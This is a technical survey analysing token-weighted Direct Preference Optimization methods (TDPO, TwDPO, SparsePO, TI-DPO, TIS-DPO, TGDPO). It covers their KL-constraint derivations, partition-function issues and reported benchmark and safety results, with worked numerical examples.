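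Saini and colleagues call the ± values uncertainty estimates. If these are standard errors, only TDPO's 0.19 lead on MT-Bench with Llama stands out among the eight differences, at about twice the standard error of the difference. If the methods were equally good, at least one of eight independent comparisons would show a difference that large about a quarter of the time. TDPO also led on MT-Bench with Qwen, and Zeng and colleagues reported a win for it on MT-Bench in 2024, so it may have a small real advantage on that test. The other three tests show no consistent difference.

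### One β for both methods

Saini and colleagues found that TDPO did best at β = 0.1 and DPO at β = 0.01. These values are at opposite ends of the range they tested, so the ideal value for either method may lie outside it. It matters more here that TDPO's best β was the higher one, because Zeng and colleagues had trained both methods at β = 0.1. If the same pattern held in 2024, the original comparison put TDPO at a favorable setting and DPO at a poor one.

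For the Mistral model in the first section, lowering DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.2 points, which is about five times the largest gap between DPO and TDPO on that benchmark in the table above.

Even comparing the two methods at the same β is not fair, because the KL term changes what β does. In the first section's example of judges who prefer the chosen response nine times in ten, DPO at β = 0.1 needs a gap of 22 between the two summed log-ratios. TDPO2 first subtracts α times the difference in sequential KL. If the KL on the rejected response is 10 higher than on the chosen one and α = 0.5, the gap has to be 27 to fit the same judgments. A fair test requires tuning β for each method or comparing whole frontiers. Christopoulou and colleagues tuned β for each method on programming and compared frontiers on movie reviews, and TDPO2 didn't outperform TDPO1 on either.

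Model size explains less of the disagreement. The 2024 gains came from models of 0.8 and 2.8 billion parameters, while the two models in the 2026 test were larger and already instruction-tuned, which may leave any method less room to improve them. But TDPO2 scored below DPO on both Pythia-1.4B and StarCoder-1B, which are smaller than Pythia-2.8B.

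## What a weight on a token means for the KL constraint

Standard DPO gives every token's log-ratio a weight of 1. Several methods instead use weights that vary by token and are larger for tokens that seem to matter more. The weights come from additional models, the model in training or the text itself. Because β multiplies the same log-ratios, changing a token's weight amounts to changing β for that token.

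Researchers disagree about how a weight on a token affects the KL constraint. Some expect a heavily weighted token to stay closer to the reference model, and others expect it to move further away. Either can happen, depending on whether the preference data determine each token's reward or only the total for the response.

### The optimum at one position

Give each position its own coefficient β_t, the local KL strength. After a prefix s, the policy's next-token distribution should maximize

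$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\,Q(s,z)-\beta_t\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\bigr),$$

where Q(s, z) is the value of choosing token z. The solution has the usual exponential form, with β_t in place of β. Solving it for the value gives

$$Q(s,z)=\beta_t\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)}+\beta_t\log Z_t.$$

The log-ratio now has the coefficient β_t. Multiplying the term β × log-ratio in a loss by a weight w therefore corresponds to setting β_t = wβ, so a weight of 2 doubles the local KL strength.

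Suppose a token has a reward of 0.1 and β is 0.1. Leaving out the partition term, its log-ratio at the optimum is 1 with weight 1 and 0.5 with weight 2. The partition term changes both values but not which is larger. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between this token and another with zero reward, the optimal policy gives the rewarded token a probability of 73% with weight 1 and 62% with weight 2. A larger weight keeps the policy closer to the reference model because a smaller shift in probability represents the same reward.

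Zhao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in their derivation of Se-DPO. They multiply each implicit token reward by a "credit" c_t = β/β_t, so a token with high credit has a small β_t and can move far from the reference model. But their equation for the implied reward, which matches the one above, has β_t as the multiplier. Dividing by β gives a credit of β_t/β, the reciprocal of their definition. With β = 0.1 and a credit of 2, β_t is 0.05 under their definition but 0.2 under their loss. For a reward of 0.1, the log-ratio is then 2 under the definition and 0.5 under the loss.

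At the optimum of Zhao and colleagues' loss, important tokens are under the tightest KL constraint, so their description of credit as a KL budget is wrong. Loosening the constraint on those tokens would require weights below 1. This error does not affect the algorithm or its results, because training uses the credits directly and never computes β_t. The formula for choosing credits also still holds, since it comes from an argument about reducing noise.

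### Heavier tokens get larger updates

During training, a weight also multiplies the gradient. In the Canberra pair, plain DPO pushes on every token's log-probability with strength 0.046. Suppose "Sydney" gets a weight of 3, the other four rejected tokens get 0.5 each, and the chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. The downward push on "Sydney" rises to 0.130, and the push on each of the other rejected tokens falls to 0.022.

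With one pair per prompt, the KL constraint need not determine the log-ratios, even once training has converged. Suppose judges prefer the chosen response nine times in ten, β is 0.1, and the chosen response's log-ratios stay at zero. The rejected response has two tokens, with weights 1 and 2. The loss is then minimized whenever the weighted sum of the rejected tokens' log-ratios is about −22, which many combinations satisfy. If gradient descent could change each log-ratio independently, it would move them in proportion to their weights and stop at about −4.4 and −8.8.

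| Situation | Shift with weight 1 | Shift with weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each token has a known reward of 0.1 (partition term left out) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Only the response's total is known | 4.4 | 8.8 |

The heavier token moves half as far in the first row and twice as far in the second. Real log-ratios aren't independent, because tokens share the network's parameters and probabilities must add up to one. Still, preference datasets rarely contain enough pairs to determine each token's reward, so the second row is probably closer to practice.

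In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce TwDPO, a loss that weights each token's log-ratio using the model's attention when it judges the two responses. They argue that the KL penalty holds important tokens more strictly and gives unimportant ones more freedom, because important tokens dominate the implied reward and are therefore the most vulnerable to over-optimization. Their analysis of the gradient also shows that heavily weighted tokens get larger updates, so the model learns more from them. Both claims are correct, but the stricter penalty limits how far a token's probability moves, while the larger updates move it further.

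SparsePO (Christopoulou et al.) multiplies the KL penalty at each position by a mask between 0 and 1, so β_t equals β times the mask. The aim is to keep only a few important tokens close to the reference model and let the rest diverge. A smaller mask does allow more divergence under the formula. In the example above, a mask of 0.1 raises the log-ratio from 1 to 10. The derivation divides by the mask, so the mask must be above zero, but the function that produces the learned masks can output exact zeros. On movie reviews, about 80% of the log-ratio masks were zero early in training. A token whose log-ratio and KL masks are both zero has no constraint, but it also adds nothing to the gradient, so the loss does not push its probability to change.

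In reporting their results, Christopoulou and colleagues describe zeros in the KL mask as limiting how many tokens can diverge, the reverse of the original motivation. Runs with more zeros did have lower KL divergence, as we would expect if masked tokens mostly don't diverge, but these runs also had a higher β, which lowers divergence by itself. Their coloured examples don't settle the question either, because the KL values they show are already multiplied by the mask. A low value could mean that the policy stayed close to the reference model or that the mask was small.

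### The argument from wasted KL

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that weights help a policy to spend a limited amount of KL divergence better. Their method, TI-DPO, weights the log-ratios and adds a second loss that compares the policy's own output with the two responses. The argument has four steps:

1. The true reward depends only on a small set of critical tokens.
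2. By the chain rule, the total KL divergence is the sum of the divergence at critical and non-critical positions.
3. DPO learns from a label on the whole response, so it also changes non-critical tokens, which costs KL without earning any reward.
4. TI-DPO gives non-critical tokens weights near zero, so the policy stays at the reference model there and can spend nearly all its KL on the critical tokens.

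Yang and colleagues conclude that the optimal TI-DPO policy earns strictly more reward than the optimal DPO policy at the same total KL.

The third step describes imperfect training rather than DPO's optimum. At the optimum, a token's implied reward is its own reward plus the change it makes to the value of the text. A token that has no reward of its own and doesn't change that value has a log-ratio of zero, so "is" in the Canberra example would keep its reference probability. The waste comes from learning with too little data. Yang and colleagues attribute it to spurious correlations, but they state the theorem for optimal policies.

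The fourth step also depends on how training proceeds. A weight near zero makes β_t near zero, which nearly removes the penalty for leaving the reference model at that token. The policy will stay close to the reference there only if updates from other tokens don't move it, and because all tokens share parameters, those updates will probably move it somewhat.

The measured weights don't clearly support the assumption that most are close to zero. In a worked example about a headache, words such as "it" and "is" have weights of about 0.03. But across six benchmarks, the lower quartile of the weights ranges from 0.18 to 0.70. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, three quarters of the weights are at least 0.70.

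The theorem also assumes equal total KL, which neither loss enforces. The idea could still describe a real benefit when data are scarce. Testing it would require taking models with the same total KL and measuring KL separately on critical and non-critical tokens.

### Partition functions that do not cancel

With a local KL strength, as in TDPO, each Z_t depends on its prefix. Subtracting one response's score from the other's cancels DPO's single Z(x), but it generally leaves a remainder from the Z_t terms.

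The two-token example from the section on TDPO, where only the response (1, 1) earns a reward, shows how large the remainder can be. Here β is still 1, the first token has a weight of 1, and the second has a weight of 2. The table shows the weighted sum of log-ratios for each response under two policies. One maximizes the immediate reward at each position, with the whole reward on the last token, and the other also accounts for what can follow.

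| Response | Reward | Each position solved alone | Later positions included |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.438 | 0.680 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −0.562 | −0.320 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.000 | −0.320 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.000 | −0.320 |

When each position is solved separately, (1, 1) scores 0.438 higher than (0, 0) instead of 1 higher. The missing 0.562 is the value of β_t log Z_t at the second position when the first token is 1. When the policy accounts for later positions, the difference between any two sequences equals the difference in their rewards.

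This is a general result. Let V(s) be the best value that the policy can still expect after prefix s, net of the weighted KL penalties. The same recursion as in *From r to Q*, with β_t in place of β, gives

$$\beta_t\log\frac{\pi^*(y^t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,y^t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where V(s_t) contains the partition function of position t. Summed along a response, the intermediate values cancel, as they did for standard DPO. The plain weighted DPO loss is therefore exact for an objective with local KL strengths, provided that each weight depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens.

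If a weight also depends on the token chosen, the penalty is no longer a KL divergence. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and neither earns a reward, so the best policy should copy the reference model. But if the log-ratio has a coefficient of 2 for one token and 1 for the other, the optimal policy chooses the heavier token only 35% of the time. The penalty there is −0.079, so moving away from the reference model improves the objective.

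Zhao and colleagues solve for each position separately and acknowledge in a footnote that the partition functions don't cancel. They keep the weighted loss as an approximation and argue that, because they normalize the credits, scaling all the credits up uniformly can't increase the remainder. Their credits depend on the implicit reward of the token chosen, so the loss would not be exact even if the derivation accounted for later positions.

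Christopoulou and colleagues instead use TDPO's method of subtracting the reference model's average, which cancels β_t log Z_t within each position. This requires the mask to depend only on earlier tokens, which they assume. But one of their two kinds of mask standardizes its values across the whole response, including later tokens.

Partition functions don't appear in TI-DPO because Yang and colleagues treat β times the log-ratio as the token's reward and put a weighted sum of these rewards into the Bradley–Terry model. But the log-ratio also contains the change in V. If β is the same at every position, these changes cancel when every weight is 1, but they generally leave a nonzero remainder when the weights differ, and the formula omits that remainder.

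Huang and colleagues avoid a separate partition function for each prefix by working with whole responses. With weights w_t that average 1, they define a weighted log-probability,

$$\log\tilde\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t w_t\log\pi(y^t\mid x,y^{<t}),$$

and do the same for the reference model. Their objective is then the expected reward minus β times the average of log(π̃/π̃_ref). Copying DPO's algebra, they arrive at

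$$\tilde\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

There is now one Z(x) per prompt, which cancels between the responses and leaves the weighted DPO loss.

The last step of DPO's derivation works because the quantity left to minimize is a KL divergence, which is smallest when the two distributions agree. In TwDPO, the average is over responses from π but the logarithm contains π̃, so the quantity is not a KL divergence and can be negative, as in the example with coefficients of 2 and 1. Huang and colleagues recognize this, calling their solution near-optimal and bounding its distance from the true optimum.

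For policies that all write responses of average length L, the bound on the total variation distance is 2√(δCL), where δ is the largest deviation of a weight from 1 and C is the largest absolute token log-ratio. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. In the training data for the first model, chosen responses average 269 tokens, and the heaviest token in a response has about 33 times the average weight. The bound then falls below 1 only if every token log-ratio is smaller than about 0.00003 in absolute value, so the theorem, though correct, gives no useful bound for a policy that has learned anything.

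The attention weights depend on both complete responses, so the exact derivation doesn't cover them either. Huang and colleagues mention that dynamic programming over tokens could give an exact solution, but they don't pursue it because it is complex. For weights that depend only on earlier tokens, dynamic programming gives the simple loss above.

### Why the weights average 1

Multiplying every weight by the same number affects the loss in the same way as multiplying β by that number. If the weights averaged 0.4 at β = 0.5, the loss would behave roughly like DPO at β = 0.2, and a comparison with DPO at β = 0.5 would mix the effect of uneven weights with that of a smaller β. TwDPO and Se-DPO avoid this by scaling the weights to a mean of 1 within each response, the same mean as in DPO. SparsePO's masks lie between 0 and 1 and have no such scaling, so its nominal β overstates the average local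 KL strength.

In an ablation, Huang and colleagues made the weights of each response sum to 1 instead of averaging 1, and raised β from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate. This 400-fold increase is close to the average response length in that experiment, about 360 tokens. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MT-Bench score fell from 7.19 to 6.79 and its Arena-Hard win rate fell from 52.1% to 44.6%, while its length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose slightly, from 60.8% to 62.0%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the smaller scale of the weights makes the objective reward the average token rather than the whole response.

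In Zhao and colleagues' method, a small network learns the credits from the same preference loss. Once the policy orders most pairs correctly, the network can lower the loss by increasing the credits without limit, and normalization prevents that. The Canberra pair, for example, has a loss of 0.622, which would fall to 0.206 if every credit were 10. Zhao and colleagues give another reason to normalize. They worry that the network could reduce the loss trivially by shrinking all the credits toward zero. This is less likely, because credits of zero give every pair a loss of log 2, or 0.693, which is higher than the Canberra pair's current loss.

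Normalization doesn't prevent the network from lowering the loss by shifting weight between tokens. Moving weight onto "Sydney" as above, with the rejected weights still averaging 1, lowers the loss from 0.622 to 0.568 without changing the policy. Dividing by the average over the response also makes each weight depend on later tokens, which breaks the condition under which the partition functions cancel exactly.

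### A constraint set by position

The clearest example of a local KL strength is a fine-tuning loss that Qi and colleagues proposed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) to protect safety training. The loss restricts the early tokens of a response more than the later ones. Qi and colleagues found that safety training had changed chat models mainly in the first few tokens of their responses, where a refusal begins. Further fine-tuning can easily undo that change, even on harmless data.

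The loss uses single responses instead of preference pairs, and the reference model is the safety-trained model. Write ℓ_t for the token log-ratio at position t. The loss for one response is

$$\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\bigl(1+e^{-\beta_t\ell_t}\bigr).$$

The upward push on each token's log-probability is 2σ(−β_t ℓ_t). At the start of training, ℓ_t is zero and the push is 1 for every token, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Once the policy has made a token e times as likely as the reference model does, the push falls to 0.24 if β_t is 2, but only to 0.95 if β_t is 0.1. A large β_t limits how far a token moves without changing how fast it moves at first. The factor 2/β_t separates these two effects, which a DPO weight combines.

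Qi and colleagues set β_t high for about the first five tokens and low for the rest. After several kinds of fine-tuning attack, models trained with this loss complied with harmful requests much less often than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning. The loss also kept most of the benefit of fine-tuning on harmless tasks. They tested chat models of about 7 billion parameters, and the protection applies only when the model's provider controls the loss, as in a hosted fine-tuning service.

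Because these strengths depend only on position, they would also satisfy the condition for an exact weighted DPO loss. But using the same schedule in DPO would give the early tokens larger gradients as well as a tighter constraint. With one pair per prompt, the policy might then move furthest on the tokens the schedule was meant to protect.

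## Token weights estimated with additional models

A preference pair doesn't show which tokens decided the judgment, so a weighted loss needs another source for its weights. For TIS-DPO, Liu and colleagues took them from two additional language models. One model, π⁺, leans toward the kind of text that people prefer, and the other, π⁻, toward the kind they reject. Comparing the two models' probabilities for a token gives it a score, h_t, which an exponential turns into a weight:

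$$h_t=\log\pi^+(y^t\mid s_t)-\log\pi^-(y^t\mid s_t),\qquad w_t=k\,e^{\,\mu\,\min(U,\;\max(L,\;h_t))}.$$

As before, s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The formula clamps the scores, raising any below L to L and lowering any above U to U, because a few extreme weights could make training unstable. The defaults are k = 1, L = −0.5 and U = 1.5, with μ = 1 for chosen responses and μ = −1 for rejected ones. A token typical of good text therefore gains weight in a chosen response and loses it in a rejected one:

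| Score | Weight in a chosen response | Weight in a rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 4.48 | 0.22 |

The limits are asymmetric, so the loss emphasizes what the chosen response got right far more than what the rejected one got wrong. For example, if "Canberra" scores 2 and "Sydney" scores −2, their weights are 4.48 and 1.65. Each weight multiplies both the token's log-ratio and its KL term, and stays fixed during training.

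### Three ways to build the pair of models

Liu and colleagues tried three ways of obtaining π⁺ and π⁻:

- TIS-DPO(P) uses one model with two system prompts, one asking for a harmless assistant and the other for a harmful one. It needs no extra training.
- TIS-DPO(S) fine-tunes one copy of the model on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones, for three epochs each.
- TIS-DPO(D) runs DPO for one epoch on the preference data, then again from the same starting model with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

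The TIS-DPO paper estimates that the two trained versions require about three times as much training as DPO, counting one epoch for each additional model and one for the final run. This estimate excludes the extra fine-tuning epochs for TIS-DPO(S).

The reversed model fixes a weakness of the implicit token reward, which is small for important tokens to which the reference model already assigns a high probability. In the New Mexico example, if the reference model gives "Fe" a probability of 0.9 after "Santa", DPO's log-ratio for "Fe" is only 0.09, even though the answer depends on that token. A model trained on reversed preferences would lower the probability to 0.55, while the forward model would raise it to 0.985. The score log(0.985/0.55) is 0.58, much higher than DPO's log-ratio.

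### The ideal dataset

Liu and colleagues derive the weights from importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another by reweighting each sample. The distribution they want is an ideal dataset D*, in which the next token has the same expected reward R* after every prefix. They argue that no token would then matter more than any other. Among the datasets that meet this condition, they choose the one closest in KL to the real data D:

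$$D^*=\frac{D}{w},\qquad w=k\,e^{\mu r}.$$

Here r is the token's reward. For each prefix, μ must make the average reward equal R*, and k must make the probabilities sum to one.

Liu and colleagues want R* to be higher for chosen responses, but the signs they give μ in TIS-DPO push the averages for chosen and rejected responses toward each other. Suppose that after some prefix, a good token with reward 1 and a bad token with reward 0 appear equally often in the data. Dividing by w lowers the good token's share in the ideal dataset to 27% when μ = 1 and raises it to 73% when μ = −1. TIS-DPO uses μ = 1 for chosen responses and μ = −1 for rejected ones, so its ideal chosen responses are worse than the real ones and its ideal rejected responses are better.

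The loss still emphasizes good tokens because the derivation inverts the weight. Importance sampling multiplies a token's advantage by 1/w, and solving for the token's value then multiplies the log-ratio by w. As in the previous section, a large weight means a small shift at the theoretical optimum but a large gradient during training. The derivation therefore supports less emphasis on the good tokens of a chosen response, even though the gradient gives them more.

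The constants don't satisfy the definition either. With μ = 1, the expected reward is 0.27 in the first example but 0.77 after a prefix where the good token makes up 90% of the data, so R* differs between prefixes. In the first example, k would also have to be 0.68 instead of 1 for the probabilities to add up to one. Where every available token has a reward of zero, reweighting can't move the average away from zero. According to the appendix, R* has to lie between the lowest and highest rewards in the data, so the ideal dataset often won't exist.

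### A bound that shrinks as the gap grows

The case for equal token rewards rests on the paper's Theorem 1, which concerns noisy pairs, meaning pairs whose chosen response has a lower average token reward than the rejected one. Write Δ for the expected gap between the two averages, c for the width of the interval containing every token reward, and n for the length of both responses. The theorem then reduces to

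$$P(\text{noisy pair})\le\exp\!\Bigl(-\frac{n\,\Delta^2}{c^2}\Bigr).$$

The bound on noise in Liu and colleagues' formula falls as the difference between the average rewards grows. With 100 tokens and c = 1, it is 0.37 for a difference of 0.1 and 0.018 for a difference of 0.2. In the main text, they wrongly conclude that a greater difference means more noise, but in the appendix they correctly explain that a large enough difference and a narrow range of rewards keep noise down.

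They also argue that greater fluctuation in token rewards makes noise more likely. For a gap of 0.2, widening the range to c = 2 does raise the upper bound on noise from 0.018 back to 0.37, but a higher upper bound doesn't imply more noise. If every chosen token earned exactly 0.6 and every rejected token exactly 0.4, no pair would be noisy, however wide the interval in the formula.

The proof also relies on McDiarmid's inequality, which requires the token rewards to be independent, but the rewards of neighboring words in a sentence rarely are. Even if the bound were exact, the ideal dataset would not tighten it by narrowing the range c, because reweighting changes how often each token occurs but not its reward. The settings also push the two averages together, which usually shrinks Δ and loosens the bound.

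### Safety results and controls

In tests on LLaMA2-7B trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the method works much better than its derivation suggests. Llama Guard judged the answers to harmful requests, and a separate reward model scored helpfulness on ordinary instructions.

| Training | Safe answers | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one epoch | 74.4% | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| DPO, three epochs | 79.8% | 4.6 | 8.0 |
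| TIS-DPO(S) | 89.6% | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| TIS-DPO(D) | 96.7% | 0.1 | 8.0 |
| TIS-DPO(D), every weight 1 | 74.9% | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| TIS-DPO(D), random weights | 21% | 9.2 | 6.5 |

The helpfulness score for TIS-DPO(D) was no lower than DPO's, so the model did not become safer just by refusing everything. Three epochs of DPO used about as much compute as TIS-DPO(D) but produced only a quarter of the gain. Setting every weight to 1 removed almost all of the gain, so the uneven weights account for most of the improvement.

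The random-weight result is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues drew the weights at random between L = −0.5 and U = 1.5. Taken literally, this means a quarter of the weights were negative, and a negative weight on a chosen token rewards the policy for making that token less likely. The control would then combine uninformative weights with corrupted training, which could explain why it scored so far below equal weights.

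A uniform change in scale doesn't explain the gain either. Because k multiplies every weight, changing it has the same effect as changing β. Safety was 95.8% at k = 0.5 and 95.2% at k = 2, which correspond to β = 0.05 and β = 0.2. The paper reports no such sweep for DPO, so DPO may score above its 74.4% baseline at a different β.

Wider clamping limits had little effect until the range reached −4 to 8, where safety fell to 91.8%. That range allows a chosen token to weigh almost 3,000 times as much as a neutral one.

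The prompted version's results on LLaMA2-7B are unreliable because all except the win rates are identical to TDPO's, probably through a copying error. The paper's results table also lists the same scores for LLaMA2 and Mistral on the Anthropic data, 81.4% with TIS-DPO(S) and 92.6% with TIS-DPO(D), though the two models' other scores differ. For Mistral, the prompted version's results don't duplicate TDPO's, and its safety was slightly below DPO's on both datasets (80.1% against 81.2%, and 61.8% against 63.3%).

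Liu and colleagues blame the gap between the dataset's text and what the model would write. They tested this by having the model generate its own pairs with contrasting prompts, and on that data TIS-DPO(P) reached 68.3% against DPO's 49.8%. This setup favors the method, though, because when prompts of the same kind produce both the pairs and the scores, the score measures almost exactly how strongly each token indicates which prompt produced it.

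Liu and colleagues also swapped the labels on 20% of the pairs. Safety fell by 9.2 points for DPO and 3.5 for TIS-DPO(D), and they interpret the smaller drop as robustness to noise. In relative terms, though, TIS-DPO(D) did worse, since its rate of unsafe answers doubled (from 3.3% to 6.8%) while DPO's rose by about a third (from 25.6% to 34.8%).

During training, the chosen reward rose under TIS-DPO but fell under DPO. However, the TIS-DPO reward includes the token weights. If one token has a log-ratio of +0.4 and three others have −0.5 each, the unweighted sum is −1.1. With a weight of 4.48 on the first token and 0.61 on each of the others, the sum is about +0.9. A rising weighted reward therefore doesn't show that the chosen response became more likely.

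The weights also rise with position in long responses. Liu and colleagues think this happens because DPO-trained models have more context at later positions. Multiplying the weight by 0.995 for each successive token, which leaves the 200th token with 37% of its original weight, raised safety from 96.7% to 97.9%.

### Guidance from a teacher's token rewards

The *TGDPO* loss (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) can use scores from any token-level reward model. It replaces the β in front of each token's log-ratio with β f(r̂), where r̂ is the token's score and f is a positive function, so f(r̂) acts as the token's weight.

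Their derivation starts from an objective for whole responses with a reward for every token, and splits it into a separate problem for each position. They prove that the separate maxima add up to at least the joint maximum. This gives an upper bound, however, and the policy that solves each position alone can still be worse overall because it ignores how a token affects later rewards. The next step changes the reward at each position:

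$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Bigl[\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta f(\hat r(s,a))}-\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Bigr].$$

Dividing the reward by f keeps the penalty an ordinary KL divergence, even though f depends on the token. This avoids the problem from the previous section, where token-dependent weights on the penalty let the policy raise its objective by moving away from the reference model. But the policy now maximizes r/f instead of r, which can reverse the ranking of two tokens.

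Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives two one-token answers a probability of 0.5 each. Their rewards are 1 and 0.8, and f is 2 for the better answer and 1 for the other. Without guidance, the best policy chooses the better answer 55% of the time. The objective above in effect divides each reward by f, giving 0.5 and 0.8, so its best policy chooses the better answer only 43% of the time. Adding 1 to both rewards doesn't change the preference between the answers, but it lowers that figure to 31%.

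Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a)=\beta f(\hat r(s,a))\Bigl[\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\log Z(s)\Bigr].$$

The partition function now has a coefficient that changes with the token, so it doesn't cancel even between two tokens that follow the same prefix. Zhu and colleagues eliminate it from the loss using a new theoretical result. Leaving it out makes a large difference in the example, where a policy that fits the preferences perfectly under the weighted log-ratios alone chooses the better answer 53% of the time. The simplified loss therefore gives more sensible results here than the objective it comes from, and the derivation can't explain why it works.

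In practice, TGDPO takes r̂ from DPO's implicit reward. Zhao and colleagues classify the source of r̂ as a teacher model and list training that model as the added overhead. TGDPO therefore mainly requires one earlier training run and a scoring pass over the data. Zhu and colleagues report that the method is robust to variations in the token rewards and gives some control over how fast training converges. They also report gains over DPO of up to 7.5 points on MT-Bench, but a gain of that size could easily be noise on such a small test.

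### Selecting tokens with an oracle

SePO, introduced in 2024, uses an oracle model to select which tokens to train on. Zhao and colleagues list it among several methods that compute token importance outside the training loop. Selecting tokens is equivalent to using a weighted loss in which every weight is 0 or 1.

Selection concentrates the change on fewer tokens. If the gap of 22 from the earlier example at β = 0.1 were spread evenly across a 300-token response, each token would shift by 0.07. If an oracle selected 60 of those tokens, each would have to shift by 0.37, and the other 240 would move only as a side effect of updates to the selected tokens. A selection error is also harder to correct than a poor weight, because a discarded token contributes nothing to the loss.

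### Gradient weights and a third response

TI-DPO doesn't train an additional model. Yang and colleagues compute the weights from the policy's gradients and add a third response, which the policy generates during training. For each response in a pair, the weights take four steps:

1. Run the policy on the response and take the largest logit at the final position, which belongs to the model's most confident guess for the next token.
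2. Compute the gradient of that logit with respect to each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the network), and add up the absolute values of its components.
3. Divide these sums by their total, so that the scores of all tokens add up to 1.
4. Mix the scores with a bell curve centered on the middle of the response, at λ = 0.7 for the scores and 0.3 for the curve.

The bell curve is meant to counteract language models' tendency to neglect the middle of a text. On a five-token response like the one in the Canberra pair, its value at the first token is 28% of its value at the center, so the curve gives the deciding word a lower value than "the".

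The gradient measures how much a token influences the model's last prediction, not how much it influenced the judge. The calculation doesn't use the preference label, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses would leave every weight unchanged.

This formula can't produce the published weights directly. In the headache example, "promptly" has a weight of 1.00 and "avoid" has 0.92 in the same response. Gradient scores that sum to 1 can't produce two weights that large, even with the bell curve's contribution, so Yang and colleagues must have rescaled the weights at some point.

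The third response acts as an anchor. Write d, b and c for the token log-ratios of the anchor, the chosen response and the rejected response at the same position. The triplet loss is

$$\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_t(d_t-b_t)^2-\sum_t(c_t-d_t)^2+m\Bigr),$$

where m is a margin. It pulls the anchor's log-ratios toward those of the chosen response and pushes them away from those of the rejected one. The full objective adds 0.1 times this loss to the weighted DPO loss. But log-ratios show how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not what a text means. If the chosen response has log-ratios near zero, any anchor that the policy treats much as the reference model does will count as close to it, whatever the anchor says.

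Yang and colleagues estimate that TI-DPO takes about twice as long to train as DPO, mainly because of the additional backward pass for the gradient scores. Their ablations on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct cover six kinds of task, including mathematics, code and instruction-following. The averages across the six are:

| Variant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.0 |
| Random weights | 55.2 |
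| Equal weights | 56.6 |
| No triplet loss | 58.3 |
| No bell curve | 58.5 |
| Full TI-DPO | 60.7 |

Estimated weights score about four points higher than equal weights. Random weights score only 1.4 points lower than equal weights, whereas in TIS-DPO random weights reduce safety by more than fifty points.

A sweep of λ suggests that the gradient scores contribute little of their own. The bell curve alone, which depends only on position, gave 79.8% accuracy on GSM8K and 80.8% on IFEval, while the gradient scores alone, which reflect the text, gave 80.2% and 81.0%. These gaps are well within the noise of tests this size.

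Yang and colleagues also compared TI-DPO with other methods, averaging scores over six benchmarks and three base models. TI-DPO scored 62.3, the reinforcement learning method GRPO 62.1, TIS-DPO 61.1 and DPO 57.7. However, recomputing the averages from the paper's separate tables for the three models gives 61.9 for TI-DPO, slightly below GRPO, which stays at 62.1. Those tables don't include TIS-DPO, so its average can't be checked. TI-DPO's answers were also more varied than DPO's, with a self-BLEU of 30.1% against 34.2%.

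### When DPO supplies the weights for DPO

TIS-DPO(D) and the practical version of TGDPO both take token scores from DPO-trained models and use them to train another model with DPO. This adds no new information about tokens. The first run produces one of many possible ways to split credit among tokens, and the second run uses that split as if it were evidence about the tokens.

Scoring tokens with a model from a first training run could still help in two ways. The first run learns from many pairs, so a phrase that appears mostly in rejected responses gets a low score even in a pair that provides little evidence about it. The scores are also available from the start of the second run, whereas in ordinary DPO they develop slowly. Zhao and colleagues found only 56% overlap between the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early and late in training.

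The loop can also amplify mistakes, such as the inflated rewards for line breaks that Chen and colleagues found. In plain DPO, equal inflation in the chosen and rejected responses cancels. TIS-DPO's formula would give a line break with a score above 1.5 a weight of 4.48 in the chosen response and 0.22 in the rejected one. The loss would then push line breaks up about 20 times as hard as it pushes them down, so the policy would learn an artifact that was harmless before. Contrasting the forward model with a reversed one protects against this if both inflate line breaks equally, but comparing a teacher only with the reference model does not.

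Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that their scores reflect more than such artifacts. They asked GPT-4 to identify the words that made a response harmless. On average, those words ranked at the 88th percentile of TIS-DPO(D)'s weights within their responses, compared with the 78th for TIS-DPO(S) and the 69th for TIS-DPO(P). Random weights would put them near the 50th. GPT-4 never saw the scores, so this check doesn't depend on the loop, but it covers safety, where a few words often reveal whether a response is a refusal.

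A more direct test would train the additional models on half of the pairs and use them to weight the other half. If the gain remained, the scores would have to reflect patterns that hold across the dataset, because the models could not have memorized the labels of the pairs they weighted.

The discriminative scoring model of Chen and colleagues doesn't generate text and avoids the bias toward likely tokens. Its scores could serve as r̂ in TGDPO, but according to Zhao and colleagues, this requires training a full additional model. If that model learns only from judgments of whole responses, the labels still don't determine how it should divide credit among tokens.

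## Token weights computed from the model in training or from the text

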